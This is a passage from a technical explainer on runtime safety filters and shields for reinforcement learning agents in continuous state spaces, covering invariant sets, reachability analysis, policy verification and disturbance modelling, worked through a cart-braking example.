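# Online verification of reinforcement learning agents in continuous state spaces: invariant sets, reachability analysis, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and predictive safety filters

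## What a runtime safety layer checks, and what makes a state safe

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A program, called the agent, repeatedly observes the state of a system, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. It adjusts its policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to increase the reward. In a robot or vehicle, the state is a list of real numbers such as positions and speeds, and the action is typically a real number too, for example a motor torque or an acceleration. The policy is usually a neural network. Engineers can measure how often the network fails in tests, but it is generally too complex for them to prove that it will never fail.

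A runtime safety layer is a separate component between the agent and the system. At every control step it receives the current state and the agent's proposed action, tests whether that action could lead to a failure, and either passes the action on or changes it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls this layer run-time assurance; other common names are "safety filter" and "shield". *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reserves "shield" for layers built on a finite abstraction of the system, and "safety filter" for layers that work directly on the original, often continuous, states.

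Runtime safety layers have the same parts, whatever they are called. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes a monitor, which tests the proposed action, and an intervention rule, which determines what the system executes if the test fails. Both rely on a fallback controller whose only purpose is to keep the system safe. This controller can be very simple, such as full braking for a car.

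One such layer, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, has flown on the F-16 fighter since 2014, with a human pilot in the agent's place. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It needed no model of the pilot, and that independence is much of the attraction for machine learning. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the layer gets no harder when the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when that controller changes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process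 Dynamics Models* (2026) replaces the pilot with a learned policy. The policy acts as long as a check finds the state recoverable, and otherwise a backup policy steers the system back into a verified set of states.

### States that are lost before anything has failed

To test an action, the layer needs a model of what the action does. Over one control period, the interval between two decisions, the model is

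s_{k+1} = f(s_k, a_k, w_k), with w_k in W.

Here s_k is the state at step k, a_k is the action the system executes, and w_k is a disturbance. The disturbance covers everything the model leaves out or gets wrong, such as wind and motor wear. The value of w_k is unknown in advance, and the layer assumes only that it lies in a bounded set W.

The designer also has to define failure. The failure set F contains every state that must never occur, and the constraint set C contains all the others. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, two aircraft in formation must stay at least 30 metres apart, so C contains every combination of positions and velocities in which they do. A safety layer that accepts any action whose next state lies in C can still allow failures, as the example of a cart on a straight track shows.

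The cart approaches a wall. Its state is s = (d, v), where d is the distance to the wall in metres and v is the speed towards it in metres per second. The action a is an acceleration between −2 and +2 m/s². The controller picks a new value every 0.5 s and holds it constant in between. The cart cannot reverse, so once braking has brought it to rest it stays at rest until the agent accelerates again. Failure means d < 0, and the constraint set is therefore d ≥ 0. To begin with there is no disturbance. If the cart does not come to rest during the period, the state after 0.5 s is

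v′ = v + 0.5a
d′ = d − 0.5v − 0.125a.

Suppose the cart is 5 m from the wall at 4 m/s and the agent proposes a = +2. Then v′ = 5 m/s and d′ = 5 − 2 − 0.25 = 2.75 m. This next state lies in C, and the cart is still well clear of the wall. But under full braking the cart needs v²/(2·2) = v²/4 metres to stop, which is 6.25 m at 5 m/s, and only 2.75 m remain. Even if it brakes fully from the next decision, it hits the wall about 0.6 s later at roughly 3.7 m/s. The layer has to reject the proposed action now, because no action at the next step can prevent the collision.

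Coasting fails the same test. With a = 0, the cart would be 3 m from the wall at 4 m/s and would need 4 m to stop. Full braking passes because it leaves the cart 3.25 m from the wall at 3 m/s, where the stopping distance is 2.25 m.

So the states of the cart fall into three regions. In some it has already hit the wall, in some it has not but inevitably will, and in the rest it can still stop. The last region is

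Ω* = {(d, v) : v ≥ 0 and v²/4 ≤ d}.

Hobbs and colleagues work through the same example with an acceleration limit of 1 instead of 2, which changes the condition to v²/2 ≤ d. A cart with weaker brakes therefore has fewer safe states, even though its constraint set is the same.

### Invariant sets

"Can still stop" is specific to carts. The general idea is a set of states that the system never has to leave. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the central notion of safety in this sense. It has a few versions, which differ in who or what chooses the action and in whether there is a disturbance.

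Take first a fixed controller π and no disturbance. A set Ω is forward invariant under π if

f(s, π(s), 0) ∈ Ω for every s ∈ Ω.

A single step from any state in Ω stays in Ω, so any number of steps does too. Whether a set is forward invariant depends on both the system and its controller. For example, the cart's region Ω* is forward invariant under full braking but not under an agent that always accelerates.

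A safety layer does not fix the controller in advance, so it needs a weaker property. A set Ω is control invariant if some controller makes it forward invariant, or equivalently if

for every s ∈ Ω there is an allowed action a with f(s, a, 0) ∈ Ω.

With disturbances the condition has to hold for all of them. Ω is robust control invariant if

for every s ∈ Ω there is an allowed action a such that f(s, a, w) ∈ Ω for all w ∈ W.

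The order of the two clauses matters because the controller commits to one action before it knows the disturbance, and that action has to work against the worst case. *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling* (2019) describes the asymmetry as a best-case choice of control and a worst-case choice of disturbance. It also gives two synonyms common in the older literature, "viable" for control invariant sets and "discriminating" for robust ones.

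A safe set is a control invariant set contained in the constraint set C, and a robust safe set is a robust control invariant set contained in C. From any state in such a set, some controller can avoid failure forever. Both conditions are necessary. C itself is seldom control invariant, as the cart example showed, and a control invariant set that overlaps with F guarantees only that the system can be kept in a set that includes failure states.

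For the cart one can check the definition by hand. Start anywhere in Ω* and brake fully for one period. If v ≥ 1, then v′ = v − 1 and d′ = d − v/2 + 1/4, and

(v′)²/4 = v²/4 − v/2 + 1/4 ≤ d − v/2 + 1/4 = d′,

so the new state is in Ω* again. If v < 1, the cart comes to rest within the period after travelling v²/4 metres, which is at most d, and a cart at rest in front of the wall is also in Ω*. Hence Ω* is control invariant, and since d ≥ 0 throughout, it is a safe set. It is also the largest one. Any state outside it has v²/4 > d, and from there even the strongest braking ends in the wall.

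Every system of this kind has a largest safe set, though it may be empty. If two sets are robust control invariant, so is their union, because a state in the union belongs to at least one of the two sets, and the action that keeps the system in that set also keeps it in the union. The same argument works for any number of sets. The union of all safe sets is therefore a safe set. It is the maximal safe set Ω*, which some authors call the viability kernel.

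Finding some safe set is usually easy. As Hsu and colleagues observe, a robot in a static environment can stay in one by standing still. For the cart, this would be the set of states with v = 0 and d ≥ 0. A more useful choice is v²/2 ≤ d, which an engineer might pick after deciding to count on only half the braking power. This set is also safe, but it excludes the state (5, 4), because 16/2 = 8 is more than 5. A layer built on it could not guarantee the safety of a cart in that state, even though the cart can stop with a metre to spare. Such a layer is conservative, meaning that it rejects actions that are safe. Conservatism does not cause collisions, but it can make the system slow or useless at its task.

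### The safety function, and why one step is enough

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) represents the layer's test as a safety function φ(s, a), which returns 1 only if the check has proved that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The function may return 0 for a safe action, perhaps because the check uses a rough bound, but it must never return 1 for an unsafe one. The actions it approves in a state are therefore a subset of the safe actions there, and any safe actions left out are rejected because the check is approximate.

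With a robust safe set Ω in hand, a suitable function is easy to write down:

φ(s, a) = 1 if f(s, a, w) ∈ Ω for all w ∈ W, and φ(s, a) = 0 otherwise.

It examines one step into the future. It nevertheless gives a guarantee for all time, by induction.

We claim that if the system starts in Ω and executes only actions with φ(s, a) = 1, it never enters the failure set and always has an approved action available.

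The starting state s_0 lies in Ω by assumption. Suppose s_k lies in Ω for some k. Because Ω is robust control invariant, some allowed action a keeps the next state in Ω under every disturbance, so φ(s_k, a) = 1. The fallback controller supplies such an action. The layer executes the agent's proposed action if it has φ = 1, and otherwise executes the fallback action or another approved one. The next state s_{k+1} therefore lies in Ω by the definition of φ. By induction, s_k lies in Ω for every k, and since Ω lies inside C, no s_k is a failure.

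The proof does not depend on the agent's policy, which may be untrained, badly trained or changing from one step to the next. Oh and colleagues conclude that, under a layer that enforces the maximal safe set, the system stays in that set for any sequence of policies that any reinforcement learning algorithm produces during training. The proof relies on the model f, the bound W and the starting condition. If a real gust exceeds W, the induction fails at that step. When these assumptions hold, the guarantee is absolute. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety, and this is the strictest. The lower two are constraints that hold with a given probability and constraints that the designer only encourages, for instance with a penalty.

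The induction covers only the moments at which the controller acts, and a cart can hit a wall between them. In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) therefore include the time between actions in their definition of a robust control invariant set. For a controller that acts once per period, they require that all states reachable at the end of the period lie in the set again, that all states reachable during the period satisfy the constraints, and that the actions respect the limits of the actuators. They then derive safety for all time from these conditions in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that mix software and physics, so that a theorem prover can check the argument. The cart meets the second condition whenever it meets the first, because it cannot reverse and is therefore closest to the wall at the end of each period.

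A finite control period also explains why φ has to test the next state instead of the present one. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) examines layers that leave the agent alone until the system reaches the boundary of the maximal safe set, then switch to the safest action. This is correct if switching is continuous, but with a control period the system can cross the boundary between updates and be in a doomed state before the layer activates. For example, the cart at (5, 4) is inside the safe set with a metre to spare, so a layer that tested only the present state would allow +2. Half a second later, the cart would need 3.5 m more than it had left to stop.

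### The general safety filter theorem

The proof above assumes an explicit safe set, which many practical safety layers don't have. Instead, they simulate the fallback controller or search for an escape route each time the agent proposes an action. Hsu and colleagues prove a theorem that also covers these layers, with one condition on the monitor and one on the intervention rule.

The monitor may approve an action only if the present state is not a failure and the fallback controller could keep the system safe forever after the action, under every allowed disturbance. The intervention rule must produce an approved action in every state where the monitor approves the fallback controller's own action. If both conditions hold and the system starts in a state where the monitor approves the fallback action, then by the theorem the system never fails, for any policy the agent might follow and any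 disturbance within the bounds. The fallback controller may never run, since the layer only has to preserve the option of using it.

Taken literally, the two conditions do not guarantee safety after the first step. A cautious monitor could approve an action that leads to a safe state and then, in that state, approve no action, not even the fallback. The condition on the intervention rule would then impose no constraint, and the layer could output anything. To prevent this, the layer should execute the fallback action whenever the monitor finds no other action it can approve. The previous approval has already established that the fallback is safe. The switching filters that Hsu and colleagues discuss work this way, and a designer who builds a layer from the theorem should treat this rule as part of it.

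### Four ways to answer one question

At each step, the layer must therefore check whether some controller could still avoid failure forever after the proposed action, whatever the disturbance does. An ideal layer would use the maximal safe set for this check and intervene only when the action might lead out of that set. According to Hsu and colleagues, nobody can compute such a layer in reasonable time for most robots of practical interest. A designer also cannot tabulate the answer for every state in a continuous space, so at least part of the check usually happens online. Practical methods differ in how they represent the safe set, which Schoellig and colleagues treat as the main division, and in how much they compute beforehand.

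- With a precomputed invariant set, engineers construct a safe set before deployment, and the layer checks that every possible next state lies in it.
- With online reachability analysis, the layer computes at each step the reachable set, meaning all states the system could be in under the proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and accepts the action if this set avoids failure and ends inside a small set already proved safe.
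- With Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, an offline computation gives each state a number, the worst-case margin to failure under the best possible control, and the layer accepts an action if that number cannot become negative in the next state.
- With a filter based on model predictive control, the layer solves an optimisation problem at each step to find the action closest to the agent's proposal from which a planned trajectory still leads safely into a small terminal set.

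On the cart any correct method must reject +2 at (5, 4). Milder actions are another matter, and there the answers can differ.

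## Deciding what to compute in advance and what to check while the agent runs

In small discrete problems, a safety layer can do almost all of its computation before the agent starts. Engineers evaluate φ(s, a) for every state and action and store the results in a table, and the layer looks up one entry at each step. A robot that moves between 1,000 squares in four directions, for example, needs only 4,000 entries. Krasowski and colleagues accept that engineers can sometimes tabulate safe actions when states and actions are both discrete, but they argue that for continuous states it is often infeasible to compute the safe actions for every state in advance. The layer therefore usually has to evaluate its safety function online, while the agent runs.

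A table grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 points per dimension, the cart's two state variables, distance and speed, require 10⁴ entries. Four state variables require 10⁸, and six require 10¹², which take up 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. φ also depends on the action, so a drone with six state variables and two motor commands needs 10¹⁶ entries, or 1.25 petabytes even at one bit each. Hamilton-Jacobi solvers usually work on grids of this kind, which is why Krasowski and colleagues put their practical limit at about four state dimensions.

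The acceleration limits stored for each cell must also be safe for every state inside it. Suppose the cart's table covers distances up to 20 m and speeds up to 10 m/s, with points every 0.2 m and every 0.1 m/s. At (5, 4), any acceleration between −2 and about −0.94 m/s² keeps the cart in the maximal safe set Ω*. But the cell around that point also contains the state (4.9, 4.05), where the upper limit is about −1.15 m/s². The table has to store the stricter limit, so a layer that uses the table rejects −1 m/s² at (5, 4) even though it is safe there. A finer grid makes the layer less conservative, but in six dimensions halving the spacing multiplies the number of cells by 64.

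This argument applies to tables but not to other kinds of precomputation. A single inequality, v²/4 ≤ d, describes the cart's maximal safe set, and a processor can evaluate it almost instantly. When a safe set has a compact description like this, engineers can compute the set offline and only test the next state at runtime.

Some information is available only at runtime, however. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) trained a mobile robot to reach a target in an arena where the obstacles moved between episodes. The robot detects them only through lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances in a fixed set of directions. Engineers cannot compute a safe set before they know where the obstacles are. They could add the obstacle positions to the state, but each obstacle on a flat floor adds two dimensions. The policy also changes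 repeatedly during training, and a proof about one version of its network does not cover any other.

Verifying the states the system actually visits is also much easier than verifying all the states it could visit. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, compare the two tasks by counting grid points. If the quantity to check changes by at most L per unit of distance and a precision of c is enough, the points can be c/L apart. A cube with sides of length 1 in n dimensions then needs about (L/c)ⁿ points, while a path of length 1 through the cube needs about L/c. With L/c = 100 and six dimensions, that is 10¹² points against 100. The comparison somewhat understates the work of online checking, because the path isn't known in advance. An online check has to cover a region that contains every path the system could take in the near future.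 That region also has six dimensions, but it starts from a single known state and stays small over a short horizon.

### The case for verifying the policy before deployment

Engineers could also try to do without a safety layer by proving before deployment that the trained policy never causes a failure. The verifier can run for hours on a cluster, whereas a layer on a robot must finish its computation within one control period. If the proof succeeds, nothing overrides the agent's actions, so no fallback manoeuvre interrupts its task. Engineers also find out before the robot moves if the proof fails.

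*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) presents the first method that proves a neural network policy safe for unlimited time. The method starts from the set X₀ of all allowed initial states and computes sets X₁, X₂ and so on. Each set contains every state the system could reach in one step from the previous set, under the policy and any disturbance within the bounds. The method stops at the first X_k that lies inside the union of the earlier sets. After that no new states can appear, so the union is forward invariant under the policy. If the union also avoids the failure set, the policy is safe forever.

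The sets are unions of polyhedra, and the user chooses in advance which directions their faces may point in. This choice, called a template, matters a great deal. In one test system, adaptive cruise control, the agent must follow another car without hitting it. Boxes bound each car's position separately and so don't capture the gap between them, which makes a crash look possible when it isn't. Octagons capture the gap, but they also bound the cars' absolute positions along the road, which grow forever, so no set ever falls inside the earlier ones. Bacci and colleagues succeeded with a template designed by hand for this system, which keeps the gap and drops the absolute positions. They needed another template for cart-pole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole.

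Another approach is to train the policy to be easier to verify. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) add the verifier's bounds on future states to the training objective and gradually lengthen the verified horizon. If one policy cannot be verified for all initial states, they group the states that failed and fine-tune a separate policy for each group. At runtime, the system selects the policy assigned to its initial state. The table shows the results of the two methods.

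| System | State variables | The proof covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 2 | unlimited time | 11 of 11 policies proved safe |
| Cart-pole | 4 | unlimited time | 4 of 6 policies with time steps of 0.001 s, 3 of 6 with 0.02 s |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | unlimited time | 20 of 22 policies, or 5 of 22 with sensor noise |
| Lane following | 3 | 80 steps | all initial states (best other method: 8 steps) |
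| Car among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 steps | all initial states (best other method: 13 steps) |
| Drone in a vertical plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 steps | all initial states (best other method: 14 steps) |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 15 steps | all initial states (best other method: 4 steps) |

Bacci and colleagues produced the proofs for unlimited time, allowing 300 seconds per policy. Their method handles only agents that choose from a finite list of actions, such as "accelerate" and "decelerate", so it would not apply directly to the cart's continuous range. A failed proof also does not show whether the policy is unsafe or the method was unable to prove a safe policy safe. They attribute the drop from 20 to 5 under sensor noise to the policies, but part of it could come from the verifier.

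Wu and colleagues verify systems with up to twelve dimensions, but only over a short horizon. Their episodes last 500 steps, and the proof for the drone in three dimensions covers the first 3% of them. They also sampled ten million initial states per system and saw no failure over whole episodes, which is strong evidence but not a proof. A proof over a fixed horizon also permits final states from which failure is already unavoidable, like the cart's state after +2 at (5, 4). The effect on performance varied. In lane following, the verified policy earned an average reward of 214, against 383 for the best unverified one, while among moving obstacles it earned slightly more than all its competitors.

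Verifying whole trajectories is still the hard part. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) finds that the mature tools examine a single decision, for example whether the network could ever output "forward" when the lidar shows an obstacle straight ahead. These tools don't need a model of the system, but without one they cannot show what happens several steps later. The survey identifies scalability as the main bottleneck for long horizons, and the field has no standard benchmarks for comparing methods. Offline verification is therefore a serious option for a finished policy when the system has few state variables and its constraints are fixed in advance, but engineers cannot yet count on a proof for most other systems.

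A failed proof also leaves developers with a policy they cannot use and no replacement for its unsafe actions. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks. The five best agents on the simpler task, Particle World, had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a formal verifier found that each of the five chose an unsafe action on some inputs. None of the hundreds of policies that Corsi and colleagues analysed was safe on every input. In a further measurement, the same five agents collided at rates between 0.2 and 0.6%, although some of the unsafe inputs may never occur in practice.

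### Running the layer only where the proof failed

Corsi and colleagues use the failed proof to decide where the agent needs a shield. Their shield checks every action against 1,000 logical formulas. In Particle World, it multiplied the computing time per episode by 31 to 40, although it changed only 5 to 11% of the actions. Most of that time went into confirming actions that were already safe.

Before deployment, they therefore use an algorithm called ε-ProVe, which splits the space of network inputs into regions and samples them until it can label each one unsafe or probably safe. Marabou, an exact verifier for neural networks, then tries to prove that each probably safe region is safe, and they treat any region it cannot prove safe as unsafe. In Particle World this left about 60,000 unsafe regions, too many to search at every step, so a clustering algorithm merges them into fewer, larger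 ones. At runtime the agent acts alone in the regions proved safe, and the shield runs everywhere else. The merged regions can include some safe inputs, so the shield runs more often than it has to. This takes extra computing time but does not affect safety.

With this division, the shield was active on 29 to 45% of steps in Particle World, and episodes took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield. On the second task, a robot that navigates without a map, the division cut the slowdown from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times. The guarantee there is weaker, because Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal proof to save time and checked the "safe" regions only by sampling. In Particle World, the proofs took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per policy on a cluster with 160 processors. That is acceptable once, before deployment, but it would be far too slow during training, since every update of the network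 invalidates the regions.

The verifier also has to prove the right property in each region. For a system like the cart, it would have to prove that the next state lies in a safe set, not merely that it isn't a failure state.

### Proving in advance that the layer always has an answer

A layer that rejects an action must have another one to offer. Kim and colleagues move the proof of this offline and leave the choice of the action for runtime. Their shield has a list of requirements on the action, the current observation and a short memory of earlier steps. Before deployment, an algorithm checks whether the list is realizable, meaning that

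for every observation o and every memory h there is an action a that meets all the requirements.

The clauses are in the same order as in the definition of a control invariant set. For real-valued variables, such a check may never terminate. Kim and colleagues prove that it always does if the current values and the action exactly determine the next values of the relevant variables. This condition excludes disturbances, so in a system with wind or wheel slip the result would hold only for the idealised model.

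In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the robot turns by a chosen angle and then moves a chosen distance. Some of the requirements prevent collisions, for example by forbidding right turns when certain lidar readings are too short. A robot that obeyed only these requirements could always stand still, and it often got stuck moving back and forth. Kim and colleagues therefore added a requirement that forbids repeating a recent action in the same place. This requirement can also forbid standing still, so it is no longer obvious that a permitted action always exists.

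They tried several versions of this rule, each for 500 episodes. In one version, the shield ran out of permitted actions in 336 of the 500 episodes. Another version, which remembered 100 steps and divided the actions more finely, never ran out in its 500 episodes. The offline check still showed that this version was unrealizable, because in some situations it permits no action. Testing had not produced any of these situations, which is a good argument for running the check.

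With the collision requirements, none of the five agents Kim and colleagues tested collided, including one that received no lidar data and had collided in 78% of its episodes without them. With the rule against repetition added, that agent collided in about 1% of episodes because some obstacles fell between the lidar beams. The offline proof covers only what the sensors detect. It also doesn't bound how long the solver needs to find the permitted action at runtime, which the researchers list as an open problem.

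The robot has no momentum in this model, so requirements on the next position are enough. For the cart, the designer would have to require v′²/4 ≤ d′ instead of d′ ≥ 0. The designer has to choose these requirements, because a realizability check does not determine which ones guarantee safety beyond the next step.

### Checking a learned certificate along the way

Henzinger and colleagues go furthest in moving the proof online. They start from a neural certificate, a network B that assigns a number to each state. The states with B ≥ 0 are meant to form a forward invariant set that contains no failures. Because B is learned, it may be wrong in places, and a layer that relies on it inherits the errors. The usual remedy is to verify B offline over the whole state space. For a satellite approaching another, a system with six state variables, an existing verifier needed 50 seconds for a network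 with two layers of 8 units and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. For a network with eight layers of 16 units, it had produced no answer after two hours.

The online monitor checks B only where the satellite could soon be. At each step it computes a region that contains all states the satellite could reach within a chosen horizon, using known limits on the thrust and no knowledge of the policy. If this region touches the failure set, the monitor looks for the boundary B = 0 in between and verifies the certificate there. The network is piecewise linear, so the monitor only has to check a set of linear inequalities for each piece of the boundary. With horizons of up to 200 steps, or 20 seconds, a check took less than 16 milliseconds on average, compared with a control period of 100 milliseconds. The monitor also found errors in the network on which the offline verifier had timed out.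 It found them in 5 of 323 runs with a horizon of 40 steps and in 164 with a horizon of 200 steps.

The horizon has to be long enough for the fallback controller to act. Henzinger and colleagues have the monitor look 2ε + h seconds ahead, where ε is the time between observations of the state and h is the time the controller needs. The horizon includes two observation periods because a check can take up to one period and its result has to remain valid until the next result arrives. A cart travelling at 5 m/s needs 2.5 s to brake to rest, so with ε = 0.5 s the monitor would have to look 3.5 s ahead.

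Their proof requires every check to finish in time, which an average of 16 milliseconds doesn't establish. They also acknowledge that close to the edge of the certified set, a warning may come too late for the fallback to prevent a failure. So the monitor reduces the offline work, but engineers still need to verify a fallback separately. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, uses violations found at runtime to retrain the policy and the certificate. Because it treats the dynamics as unknown, it cannot guarantee that the result is correct.

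### A rule for dividing the work

Engineers should compute offline whatever depends only on the model, the disturbance bounds and the fixed constraints. They have to leave whatever depends on the current state, the proposed action or newly detected obstacles until runtime. The four methods divide the work as follows.

| Method | Offline | Online, at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Precomputed invariant set | the safe set and a controller that keeps the system in it | test whether every possible next state lies in the set |
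| Online reachability analysis | the fallback controller and a small set in which the system can stay safely | compute the reachable set under the proposed action and the fallback manoeuvre, and compare it with the obstacles and the small set |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | the worst-case margin to failure for each state, and the action that maximises it | look up the margin of the possible next states |
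| Filter based on model predictive control | the terminal set, its controller and the safety margins for disturbances | search for a safe plan whose first action is as close as possible to the agent's proposal |

If a new obstacle, such as a wall, appears inside a precomputed safe set, the set is no longer safe, and the engineers need a new one or a method that checks the obstacle online. Online reachability analysis and predictive filters handle new obstacles better because they check the whole predicted motion against the obstacles at every step. But the set in which the motion ends must also be free of obstacles. For a car among parked vehicles, the set of states in which the car is at rest is usually a good choice. It may not be when obstacles move, and Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to build a predictive filter for moving obstacles that preserves the safety guarantee.

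Every computation in the online column has to finish within one control period, even in the worst case. For the cart, that period is 0.5 s. If a computation overruns, the layer should execute the fallback action it verified at the previous step, so it needs to store that action before starting the new computation.

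## Setting the dynamics model, the disturbance bounds and the safety requirement

The guarantees of all four methods depend on the model f, the disturbance set W and the failure set F that engineers supply. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a safety proof is about a mathematical model and applies to the real system only as far as the model is adequate.

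### A simple model with a bounded disturbance

The model has to be conformant, but it does not have to be accurate. A model is conformant if its predictions, taken over every disturbance in W, include everything the real system can do. Krasowski and colleagues note that a conformant model can be much simpler than the system, which makes verification faster. A conformant model always exists, because W can be made large enough that any next state is possible. Hsu and colleagues mention this extreme case, but a layer using such a model could never verify an action.

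*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano et al., 2026) describes how to find a smaller set. Engineers first write deterministic equations, derived from physics or fitted to data. They then add uncertain terms where the equations may be wrong, such as an offset to a brake's friction coefficient. Finally, they choose the smallest ranges for these terms that still let the model cover all recorded measurements.

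For the cart, suppose that slopes, wind and worn brakes change the commanded acceleration by at most w̄, so the real acceleration is a + w with −w̄ ≤ w ≤ w̄. The worst case is always w = +w̄, which makes the cart both faster and closer to the wall. Full braking then slows it by only 2 − w̄, and the maximal safe set shrinks to

v²/(2(2 − w̄)) ≤ d.

With w̄ = 0.2, the stopping distance from 4 m/s rises from 4 m to 16/3.6 = 4.44 m. To test an action in state (5, 4), the layer computes the worst next state, v′ = 4 + 0.5(a + 0.2) and d′ = 3 − 0.125(a + 0.2), and checks that v′²/3.6 ≤ d′. The inequality holds for actions up to about −1.46 m/s².

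| Disturbance bound (m/s²) | Stopping distance from 4 m/s | Largest allowed action at (5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 m | −0.94 m/s² |
| ±0.2 | 4.44 m | −1.46 m/s² |
| ±0.4 | 5.00 m | −2 m/s² |
| ±0.5 | 5.33 m | none |

With a bound of ±0.5, the cart's worst-case stopping distance exceeds the 5 m available, so the layer can no longer certify the state. The cart might well stop in time, since a disturbance seldom pushes at full strength throughout a manoeuvre, but certification must cover the worst case. A layer designed for ±0.5 would have slowed the cart earlier and allowed at most 3.87 m/s at this distance. A larger bound therefore lowers the permitted speed everywhere, even when there is no wind.

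Where the disturbance enters the equations also matters. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, model poor grip as a factor that reduces the commanded acceleration or braking. If the cart's brakes deliver at least 90% of the commanded force, its stopping distance is again 4.44 m. But the factor has no effect on a coasting cart, whereas a downhill slope still speeds it up, so a designer who expects slopes needs the offset.

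### Checking the bound against recordings

Conformance checking tests whether recorded behaviour lies within the model's predictions. For the moving cart, an engineer can measure the speed at the start and end of many control periods and compute w = (v′ − v)/0.5 − a for each. The bound of ±0.2 conforms to the recordings if every w lies within it.

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, define three versions of the test for longer recordings.

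- Reachset conformance requires every measurement to lie in the model's reachable set at that time. This is enough to rule out collisions, because whatever the model cannot reach, the system cannot reach either.
- Trace conformance requires the model to reproduce each whole recording with a single sequence of disturbances. Suppose a pendulum gets one push, to the left or to the right, and both later readings equal the push. "Left, then right" passes the reachset test, since each reading is possible on its own, but no single push produces both.
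- Simulation conformance compares the internal states as well as the outputs, one step at a time, starting from each measured state. It suits safety layers, which also restart their prediction from the measured state at every step, but it requires measurements of all state variables.

For each version, a linear program finds disturbance sets that keep the model's reachable sets small while covering all the recordings.

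Engineers can use recorded runs to bound the probability that a new run conforms to the model, but no finite number of recordings can show that the model covers every situation. If they fit d numbers to n recorded runs, a new run conforms with probability at least 1 − d/(n + 1), averaged over the possible sets of recordings. For the cart, d = 1 and the fitted bound is the largest deviation in n runs. A new run exceeds it only if its deviation is the largest of all n + 1, which has probability 1/(n + 1) when every run is equally likely to have the largest. For a simulated pendulum with five fitted numbers, 500 runs guarantee 95% coverage with more than 99.9999% confidence. Raising the coverage to 98% takes about 1,160 runs.

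These figures apply only if future runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues tested a car brake on a test bench in eight conditions, including wet, hot and corroded. A model fitted to six of the runs also covered the other two. But all eight used the same disc, pads and pressure command, so they don't show whether the model would cover a different pad or a gentler stop. With six runs and six fitted numbers, the formula would guarantee only 1 − 6/7, or 14%. The researchers write that useful guarantees would need far more tests.

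### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

The guarantees so far have been robust: they hold for every sequence of disturbances in W. A probabilistic guarantee assumes a distribution of disturbances and limits the chance of failure:

P(no failure at any time) ≥ 1 − δ.

If δ is above zero, failures can happen even when every modelling assumption is correct. Hsu and colleagues consider this acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where the stakes are low, but not for driving, where rare and extreme events cause much of the harm and a statistical average can easily hide them. Krasowski and colleagues see probabilistic methods mainly as an option when engineers cannot bound the errors by a set. Even a robust method gives only a probability of safety if W comes from a statistical estimate, as Mitsch and colleagues note.

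Many probabilistic methods bound the risk either per step or over a fixed horizon, and these two risks differ greatly. Suppose the cart's disturbance stays within its bound in 99% of control periods. At two decisions per second, it exceeds the bound about 72 times an hour on average. Most of these events will not cause a collision, but each one breaks the induction that the guarantee relies on.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) specifies a probabilistic safety guarantee with three numbers, N, ε and η. From every state in the computed set, some policy keeps the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The set has this property with confidence η, because the data used to compute it may have been unrepresentative. "99% safe" is therefore ambiguous without the number of steps and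 whether 99% refers to 1 − ε or η.

### Learning the bound from data

A single bound for all states is often wasteful. On a track with one wet stretch, ±0.5 might be right on the wet part and ±0.1 elsewhere. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function, can learn such differences. From recorded transitions it computes a mean μ(s, a) and a standard deviation σ(s, a) for the model error in each state and action, and the layer can use the interval

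μ(s, a) − βσ(s, a) ≤ w ≤ μ(s, a) + βσ(s, a),

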